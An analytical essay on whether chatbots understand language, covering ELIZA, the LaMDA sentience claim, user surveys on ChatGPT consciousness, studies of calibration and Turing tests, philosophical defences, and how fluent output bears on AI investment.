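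(0 I ARE 0) → (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The 4 stands for the fourth piece of the divided sentence, here "very helpful". ELIZA therefore answered, "What makes you think I am very helpful". It would have treated "You are very purple" the same way. The next time this template fitted, ELIZA used another reply from its list, so it didn't repeat itself too soon. The largest dictionary that Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

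In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. This is one of ELIZA's most impressive replies and reads like a therapist's insight, but ELIZA was apparently reusing the earlier sentence. It sometimes stored a reworded copy of a sentence containing "my" and used it later when it found no keyword in the user's input.

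Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient says he went for a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption. Weizenbaum called the background knowledge and insight they saw in the program "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". He thought an odd reply might even raise a user's opinion of ELIZA, because the user would think of a clever reason for it. The impression that ELIZA understood would collapse only when these explanations became too far-fetched.

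Weizenbaum considered the crucial test of understanding to be whether a system could draw valid conclusions from what someone told it. If a man says that he isn't married and later mentions his wife, a listener might guess that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA couldn't do this because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. It fails any reasonable test of understanding based on ability, and anyone who reads its rules can see that it has no internal representation of the people and things its users mention.

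People can therefore feel understood by a system that doesn't understand them. A system that did understand them would presumably produce the same feeling, so the feeling is only weak evidence of understanding, though it could be correct in some cases.

### Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that LaMDA, a chatbot that Google was using internally, was sentient. *Personality testing of large language models* reports that he claimed LaMDA could perceive and express thoughts and feelings, such as worry, as a human child does. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, he based his conclusion on LaMDA's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google rejected the claim, and so did other scientists.

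Unlike someone who mistakes ELIZA for a person, Lemoine knew he was talking to a machine. He also had technical training, so expertise evidently doesn't prevent the impression of a mind. But his critics couldn't refute him by pointing to a template, as Weizenbaum could with ELIZA, because nobody could read LaMDA's rules. Their better argument was that a model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings will write convincingly about worry whether or not it ever worries. LaMDA's statements about its own feelings were therefore extremely weak evidence of consciousness. They were somewhat better evidence that it could use the word "worry" appropriately, which is part of understanding the word on an ability-based account.

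In their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", Bender, Gebru and their co-authors explained such reactions much as Weizenbaum had. People who read text in a language they know automatically look for what the writer meant, and they find intentions and coherence even when there is no writer. Among people, fluency is a fair sign of knowledge, since somebody who can answer questions about tumours for ten minutes has almost certainly studied them. It is a much poorer sign in a language model, which learns to write fluently about nearly everything, including things it gets wrong.

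### What users believe about ChatGPT

In 2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT on a scale from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100 (clearly conscious). 67 percent chose a number above 1, allowing some possibility that it had conscious experiences. The full headline of the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) says that most people "say yes". This overstates the finding, because the 67 percent includes anyone who chose a low number, such as 3, and so thought that ChatGPT was almost certainly not conscious.

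*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) used the same scale in a second survey, in the summer of 2024. Of 410 US adults, 57 percent chose a number above 1, but the median answer was only 6. On another 100-point scale, they gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for abilities such as reasoning and memory, but only 12 for states such as happiness and fear. Most respondents don't seem to share Lemoine's conclusion, though more than half didn't rule it out completely.

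Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that in the first survey, people who used such tools more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to them. Long conversations might cause this belief, or people who already hold it might enjoy the conversations more. In the second survey, people who used companion apps such as Replika were more likely to hold the belief, but it had no clear connection with using chatbots such as ChatGPT.

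The second study also tested whether people who think ChatGPT has a mind trust it more. Participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their answer. The choices they saw came from earlier participants and were right 62 percent of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58 percent of the time, which left their overall accuracy unchanged.

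People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feelings took it slightly less often. There was strong evidence against the idea that believing it is conscious makes people follow its advice. But people who thought it more conscious did say they trusted it more in general, so asking users whether they trust a chatbot may give a different result from observing whether they follow its advice.

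The advice was only the name of a country, so the experiment didn't test the effect of persuasive prose. The questions were also factual, and Colombatto and colleagues point out that beliefs about whether ChatGPT has feelings might matter more when someone asks for relationship advice. People who received more accurate advice didn't follow it noticeably more often, which suggests that they relied more on their general opinion of ChatGPT than on how accurate its answers were.

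The features that make a chatbot seem conscious differ from those that make its answers seem right. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which emotional language and reflection on the chatbot's own thinking, such as "I might be wrong", did more than apparent knowledge to make it seem conscious. The same feature made some people see more consciousness and others less. Expressing doubt can also lower people's confidence in the answer, so a chatbot that does this may seem more conscious but less likely to be right.

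### Confidence that the reader can't see

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. In their experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics in which few participants were experts, and the rest were trivia.

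The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to tokens. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a model might give the letter C a probability of 46 percent and the other three letters less. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities.

The table compares people with models by how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

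| Model and type of question | Model's own probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The networks contained useful information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations left most of it out. Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were wrong.

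The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure", so they do pay attention to expressions of doubt. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident but didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

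Readers' estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to the truth when its wording matched its confidence. The researchers found this by selecting only the cases in which an unsure model had said it was unsure and a confident one had said it was sure. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before, since a non-expert can know that an answer is probably wrong without knowing which one is right.

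The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. The questions were probably harder than usual, so participants who expected a chatbot's normal accuracy would look overconfident. This could partly explain why people trusted the models too much, but not why they were so bad at telling which answers to trust. The models are also old, and newer ones may express doubt more accurately or write wrong explanations that are even harder to spot.

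Asking a chatbot how confident it is may not solve the problem. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four language models predicted their performance on tasks such as answering trivia questions and forecasting American football games. Both tended to overestimate it.

### How often models guess

Leading models differ enormously in how often they guess when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra,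 also at maximum effort. The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", and it is easy to misread:

rate = wrong answers / all questions that the model did not answer correctly

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either answered wrongly or declined to answer. It differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right, answers 18 wrongly and declines 12. Its rate is 18 out of 30, or 60 percent, but only about 20 percent of its answers are wrong. Another model gets 40 right, answers 3 wrongly and declines 57. Its rate is 5 percent, and about 7 percent of its answers are wrong. The second model is a safer source for anyone who can't check its answers, even though it gets far fewer questions right.

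The test doesn't measure how confident the wrong answers sound. But if people today are as bad at spotting wrong answers as Steyvers's participants were, a user who reads one of the first model's 18 wrong answers probably won't notice the error, especially since preference tuning can reward an assertive tone. Weizenbaum identified this problem in 1966, when he wrote that the main aim of ELIZA had been to hide its lack of understanding, and that a useful successor would have to show where its knowledge ended. A model that declines nearly every question it can't answer does this to some extent, although knowing when to decline is only a small part of understanding a subject.

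### Choosing between a person and a machine

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test as 1,023 short games with students and with paid participants recruited online. In each game, a judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes before deciding which was the person. Some models received only brief instructions to seem human and some background information. For others, the researchers added the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, usually writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world.

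| System | Judged to be the person: students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced the judges more often than the real people did. Judges who used chatbots often or knew a lot about language models were no better at telling the model from a person. But the judges rarely tested what the machine understood. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their choices, they mostly mentioned writing style and how the conversation flowed.

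ELIZA's result is the best reason not to treat the test as a measure of understanding. A 1960s program that reshuffles the user's words did about as well as GPT-4o, which can explain physics and write working code. Some judges thought ELIZA was the person because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They had learned to expect machines to be polite and well informed, and not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a person. The persona probably helped GPT-4.5 for the same reason, since it hid much of what the model could do.

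People who know they may be talking to a machine can therefore treat polished, knowledgeable text as a sign of one. Fluent text can make a chatbot seem less human and still make its answers more believable, because the judges were deciding who was human, while the participants in Steyvers's study of trust were deciding whether an answer was right.

Jones and Bergen accept that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems, not intelligence directly. They doubt that superficial tricks explain the whole result, because a machine has to seem more human than the person it is competing with. That is a fair point about GPT-4.5's 73 percent win rate, but seeming more human than a stranger during five minutes of small talk requires only a narrow range of the abilities people associate with understanding.

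### Cappelen and Dever's defence of users

Some philosophers think users are right to say that ChatGPT understands them. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the view that it is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, goals and plans. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that when asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers "Paris". They then apply to ChatGPT what people take for granted about each other: anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows something about it, anything that knows something believes it, and answering is an action, which comes from intentions and goals.

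Cappelen and Dever find it hard to take seriously the view that a chatbot answers questions but doesn't know anything. Teachers set tests because correct answers are evidence of knowledge, and a user who denies that a chatbot knows any geography can't easily explain why it keeps naming capitals correctly.

Most of the dispute is about the observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds. People almost never decide that a refrigerator has beliefs or that a neighbour has none, and if pressed, Cappelen and Dever would put the success rate well above 99 percent. They also think it is a mistake to demand a theory of understanding first. Biologists found frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. A few Mandarin speakers can find out whether somebody speaks Mandarin by talking to her, even though linguists still disagree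 about how grammar works.

ELIZA is an obvious problem for this argument. Cappelen and Dever reply that it fooled people only briefly. In one surviving transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was talking to ELIZA wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. Their claim is about considered judgements, and people have now spent far more time with ChatGPT than anyone spent being deceived by ELIZA. They reply similarly to the Chinese room and the octopus, thought experiments which show that a system could talk sensibly without a mind. They think conversation can still be evidence of a mind despite that possibility, just as we would suspect someone standing over a corpse with a knife even though he could be innocent.

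This reply works against the view that a thought experiment settles the matter. It also usefully shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who must now name something that ChatGPT lacks and explain why understanding requires it. Critics have tried to do this with grounding, among other things.

The claim about detecting minds is weaker. People built their record of success by judging whether neighbours, dogs and refrigerators have minds, and engineers made none of these from human writing. Maudlin's objection about fake apples applies here, since a quick look is reliable only where nobody is making convincing fakes. Cappelen and Dever consider whether people actually detect other *people* and assume that people have minds. They answer that audiences readily accept minds in fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But the writer of a story has already decided that an alien in it has a mind,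 so the audience isn't detecting anything.

The Turing test results also count somewhat against Cappelen and Dever. After a few minutes of conversation, judges chose ELIZA over a real person in 23 percent of games. The judges were looking for a human, not a mind, and some chose ELIZA because of mistaken ideas about AI, so the results don't test the claim directly. They do suggest that people see through even a very simple program less reliably than Cappelen and Dever think.

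People may also talk about a chatbot's beliefs without meaning it literally. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found people ascribe beliefs and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. If so, millions of people saying "ChatGPT thinks" is poor evidence of what they would conclude on reflection. Cappelen and Dever reply that this differs from saying "It's noon" at 11:55. That speaker could easily give the exact time, but people have no widely used way to describe what chatbots do without words such as "answer" and "suggest".

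*Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out a better argument for attributing beliefs to ChatGPT, one that doesn't depend on first impressions. People can predict what ChatGPT will write by treating it as a helpful assistant with suitable beliefs and goals, and the best explanation for their success may be that it has something like those beliefs and goals. Unlike a feeling of being understood, a prediction can turn out to be wrong. The argument also correctly excludes ELIZA. Anyone who assumed that ELIZA believed what users had said about their marriages would soon make bad predictions, because the program kept almost nothing they typed. But predictions about ChatGPT might also succeed because it is role-playing, since a network that imitates a helpful assistant well would be predictable in the same way.

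*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), a reply to Cappelen and Dever, accepts that chatbots' words have meaning, but also that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a habit of treating them as human. This middle position seems more reasonable than either trusting or dismissing users' impressions altogether. A user who has questioned a chatbot for an hour, changed the details and checked the conclusions has much better evidence than one who was moved by a single reply.

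Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, they have defended only part of what users may believe. They deliberately leave consciousness out of their book, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes their position as neutral on it. ChatGPT could also have beliefs and still be wrong. Cappelen and Dever compare its made-up answers with those of children, who also invent things and make claims without evidence, and nobody concludes from this that children have no minds. Users would still have reason to check ChatGPT's answers, as parents check what a child tells them before acting on it.

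## Google Bard's failed demonstration: how fluent output shapes what investors believe

Before anyone can measure how useful a chatbot is, investors often have to judge whether the company behind it will make money. Some critics argue that investors mistake fluent text for intelligence, as ELIZA's users did, but on a much larger scale. Google's chatbot Bard looks like a good test case. It made a false statement in an advertisement in February 2023, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

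The advertisement was a short animation on Twitter that presented Bard as a "launch pad for curiosity", according to the South China Morning Post's *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*. In it, someone asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answered that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile had already taken such a picture in 2004.

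Bard's false claim was worded almost like a true one. In 2022, NASA had announced that astronomers had used the Webb telescope to photograph a planet outside the solar system "for the first time", meaning the first time with that telescope. Bard may have repeated the phrase as if it meant the first time with any telescope. The false sentence reads just as well as the true one, and apparently nobody who approved the advertisement noticed the mistake.

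### What moved Alphabet's shares

Reuters reported the error on Wednesday 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell nearly 9 percent at one point that day. Microsoft's rose about 3 percent before losing some of the gain, according to Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023). In a later version under the same headline, Coulter and Bensinger add that investors traded nearly three times as many Alphabet shares as usual. But Google had also held a launch event that day that failed to impress. Investors were already worried that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, which had just announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine.

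Economists who study how news affects a share price usually calculate an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

The subtraction removes whatever affected shares in general, but it can't separate two pieces of news about the same company. Alphabet's abnormal return combined reactions to the wrong answer, the dull event and the threat from Microsoft. Researchers normally deal with this by averaging over many companies that had the same kind of news on different days, so that the unrelated news tends to cancel out. That isn't possible here because there was only one Bard advertisement.

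In Microsoft's own demonstration that week, its chatbot gave wrong figures from a financial report by the clothing company Gap. The errors came to light about a week later, and Microsoft's shares had no comparable fall. The comparison is rough, but a chatbot's mistake alone was probably not enough to cost a company $100 billion. Investors may have treated Bard's error as a sign that Google was rushing to catch up.

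The fall in Alphabet's share price is also an odd example of investors mistaking fluency for intelligence, because Bard's answer was fluent and investors sold anyway. Perhaps fluent demonstrations had made them too optimistic, but a fall on the day they learned of an error can't show that. The case is better evidence that the answer's fluency kept the people who published it from noticing the mistake.

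### Riley's argument

In November 2025, Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance, used neuroscience to support the argument about fluency and money. His essay in The Verge, *Large language mistake*, appeared with a summary saying that language is not the same as intelligence and "The entire AI bubble is built on ignoring it". Chatbots run on models of language, but human thinking, he says, is largely independent of language, so there is little reason to expect ever better language models to match human intelligence. According to Landymore's report on the essay, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, AI leaders justify enormous spending by promising such intelligence.

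The neuroscience comes mainly from *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), a review of two decades of research. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond to sentences are largely inactive while they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Language can also remain largely intact when reasoning is impaired, as in the many people with Williams syndrome who have an intellectual disability but use words and grammar almost typically.

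Linguists still dispute the general thesis. Watumull replies in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. But the evidence from patients is enough to support part of Riley's case. If a person can speak well and reason badly, fluent speech doesn't guarantee good reasoning even in people. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), including Fedorenko, warned against inferring good reasoning from fluent language and traced some people's belief in ELIZA's intelligence to that inference.

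Riley's further inference, from how brains work to what language models can become, is much weaker. The brain research identifies which areas a person uses to reason, and provides little evidence about how much a learner could work out from text. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a blog post replying to Riley, makes this distinction and points out that Fedorenko and colleagues themselves describe language as reflecting human cognition. Mahowald and colleagues likewise wrote that people convey much of their knowledge and reasoning through language, so a model can acquire non-linguistic abilities from it. Steven Piantadosi, one of the three scientists Riley relies on, had argued in 2022 that language models can learn a large part of meaning from text.

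### Removing a model's language neurons

Riley writes that people who lose language can still think, but that if you take language away from a language model, "you are left with literally nothing at all". Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), another group that included Fedorenko, tried something close to this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference and picked the top 0.1 percent for each task.

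Tasks of the same kind shared an average of 12.9 percent of these neurons, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks of different kinds. The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with those neurons' activity on the other problem in the pair, and measured how much worse the model did on the remaining tasks.

| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on tasks of the same kind | Fall on other kinds of task |
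|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

When the researchers disrupted the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly went on reasoning correctly. When they disrupted the physical reasoning neurons, the models wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. This looks much like the separation between language and thought in people. Riley's argument that language models only model language therefore looks like another case of the redescription fallacy.

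The experiment doesn't show that the models reason as well as people, or in the same way. The models received every problem as text, and the researchers disrupted only a tiny share of the models' neurons. But someone who thinks that reasoning needs machinery separate from language can no longer assume that language models lack it. In her contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Fedorenko concludes from her research that the brain's separate systems have implications for how to build robust and safe AI.

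Riley has a better argument, which is that people seldom write down some kinds of knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle. A model trained only on text may well miss some of it. This is a reason to doubt that text alone will produce every human ability, but it isn't a finding about brain areas, and it has little bearing on the office work that most customers buy.

### From intelligence to share prices

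Suppose Riley is right and language models will never match human intelligence. It still wouldn't follow that investors have overpaid. In the standard textbook account, a company is worth its expected future profits, with later profits counting for less:

value = E(profit in year 1) / (1 + r) + E(profit in year 2) / (1 + r)² + …

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand. Intelligence isn't a term in the formula, so it matters only if it changes profits. A model that understood nothing could be worth a great deal if customers kept paying for its work. Even complete understanding might not keep a model profitable if a rival sold the same service for less.

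Riley's argument matters more for a company whose price depends on the chance that it will build a machine that can do nearly any job. In an invented example, a company is worth $300 billion if its models stay useful but limited and $10 trillion if they become that capable. An investor who thinks the second outcome is 10 percent likely should value the company at $1.27 trillion. If Riley's essay persuades her that the chance is only 5 percent, the value falls to $785 billion, a loss of more than a third. So she would have good reason to care about the science. But she could value the company at more than a trillion dollars without believing that its chatbot was intelligent, so a price that high isn't evidence that she believed it.

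### Whether fluency moves investors

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Emily Bender (2026) describes chatbots as a "parlour trick" that has been very effective at attracting venture capital. Fluent text leads people to imagine a mind behind it. The label "AI" then groups chatbots with unrelated systems, such as programs that predict protein shapes, so salespeople can use the impression chatbots make to sell those systems too. Bender traces the label to the 1950s, when researchers applying for a grant needed one attractive name for a varied list of research problems.

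As evidence, Bender cites global investment in AI of $252.3 billion in 2024 and a 64 percent share of US startup funding in the first half of 2025. These figures show that companies labeled as AI attracted a lot of money, but not why. Investors may have been influenced by fluent answers, by products that customers wanted, or by what other investors were doing. The figures also cover everything sold as AI, so if Bender is right that the term lumps together unrelated technologies, they are a poor measure of how much money chatbots attracted.

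In 2001, the economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that had changed their names to internet-style "dotcom" names during the boom of the late 1990s. Abnormal returns added up to about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement, whether or not a company did much business on the internet. Because many companies changed their names on different days, this is far stronger evidence that a label can move share prices than Alphabet's fall on a single Wednesday. It supports the part of Bender's account that concerns labels, though investors in those companies hadn't been talking to a fluent chatbot.

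Some firms have evidently thought the AI label valuable enough to lie about. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. Delphia had falsely said that it used machine learning on its clients' data to make predictions. In June 2024, the commission accused the founder of Joonko, a recruitment startup that advertised its use of AI, of defrauding investors of at least $21 million, partly by inventing customers and revenue. An investor who believes a false claim about a company's technology or customers has been deceived about facts, however well the company's software writes.

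In a 2012 experiment by Kristina Rennekamp, small investors reacted more strongly to company announcements that were easier to read, raising their valuations more after good news and lowering them more after bad news. Clear writing therefore made them rely more on what they read. Allen Hu and Song Ma studied videos of startups pitching to investors and found that warm, enthusiastic pitches were more likely to win funding, but that the startups funded after such pitches later did worse than other funded startups. This suggests that a good delivery can mislead experienced investors as well as amateurs.

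Research on pitches written by AI is less reliable. In 2023, the business lender Clarify Capital surveyed investors and business owners and reported that they found GPT-4's pitches more convincing than ones written by people. The survey was done for publicity, and no money was at stake.

None of these studies tests whether a chatbot's fluency makes investors overvalue the company that built it. An experiment could give investors the same accounts and accuracy figures for a company, but show some of them polished samples of its chatbot's writing and others clumsy ones. Higher valuations from the investors who saw the polished samples would support Bender. There is still little evidence that fluency itself influences investors. Such an effect is plausible, since readers overrate long explanations, but professional investors can also look at sales figures and technical tests.

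### Paying for finished work

Defenders of the high valuations can reply that customers pay for work, whether or not the system understands it. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures fairly directly whether AI agents can do such work. It gives them real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture and video animation, and judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

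Riley's essay appeared a month after the 2.5 percent result. At the time, someone who judged the models only by the freelance work they completed could reasonably have thought that fluent conversation had made investors too optimistic. A year later, the best score was more than sixteen times as high, which makes the earlier optimism look better founded. But the higher score doesn't show why investors were optimistic, and they may have been right for a bad reason.

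The index also leaves out some information a business would want. Fable 5.2 still failed on nearly six projects in ten, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones will fail has to pay somebody to check the work. On an ability-based account of understanding, the successes are evidence that the model understands, but only for the kinds of project it completed.

Revenue is a different sort of evidence because customers risk their own money. Fluent answers can fool them too, but a business that keeps renewing a contract has had time to find out whether the work is any good. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, whether or not the answer is right. Repeated sales are therefore better evidence that the text was useful than a single sale, which shows only that somebody expected it to be.

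Some revenue also comes from within the AI industry. Bender mentions Mercor, a startup that finds doctors, lawyers and other experts to label data for AI companies. In late 2025 it was valued at $10 billion, twenty times its annual revenue of $500 million. If Mercor's customers pay with money they raised from investors, its sales partly reflect investors' confidence in AI and can't independently justify that confidence.

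### Betting on more than text

Investors who agree with Riley can still invest in AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a long-standing critic of language models, left the company in late 2025 and founded AMI, a startup developing systems that learn from video and other sensory data. Meta was making nearly the opposite bet about what intelligence requires. Landymore reports that it was spending billions on a new division that aims to reach superintelligence with language models.

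TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?* summarises a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown of Google DeepMind. When the moderator asked whether language models understand, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of". LeCun argued that a leading model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person half a million years to read. He said a child takes in roughly as many bytes through the eyes by the age of four, in 16,000 waking hours, yet no robot can learn to clean a kitchen and no car can learn to drive in 20 hours as a teenager can. Brown answered that speed of learning isn't the same as ability, since a cat learns to walk in a week and a human takes a year.

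LeCun's comparison probably overstates how much a child learns from sight, because each moment of vision is mostly the same as the last and the extra bytes add little. His point about kitchens is harder to answer, and it matters commercially because much paid work involves handling things. It supports investing in a different kind of AI for that work, but it doesn't show that a company selling legal research or computer code is overvalued.

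*The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, says that language models underpin the vast majority of AI investment and have turned out "far more grounded than critics expected". The largest single investment came on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. According to the Associated Press, it raised about $81 billion at $83 a share and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion in the first day's trading. Within a week the shares had fallen below $83, and by 4 December, Fortune reported, they were about 45 percent above that price. It is unlikely that the evidence about what Claude understands changed that much in two weeks.

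The Bank of England warned in the same month that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system. Reuters reported that the largest cloud computing companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It also said share prices depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expected. Those profits could fail to appear even if language models understand everything they write, for example if competition drives down prices or data centres cost more than they earn.
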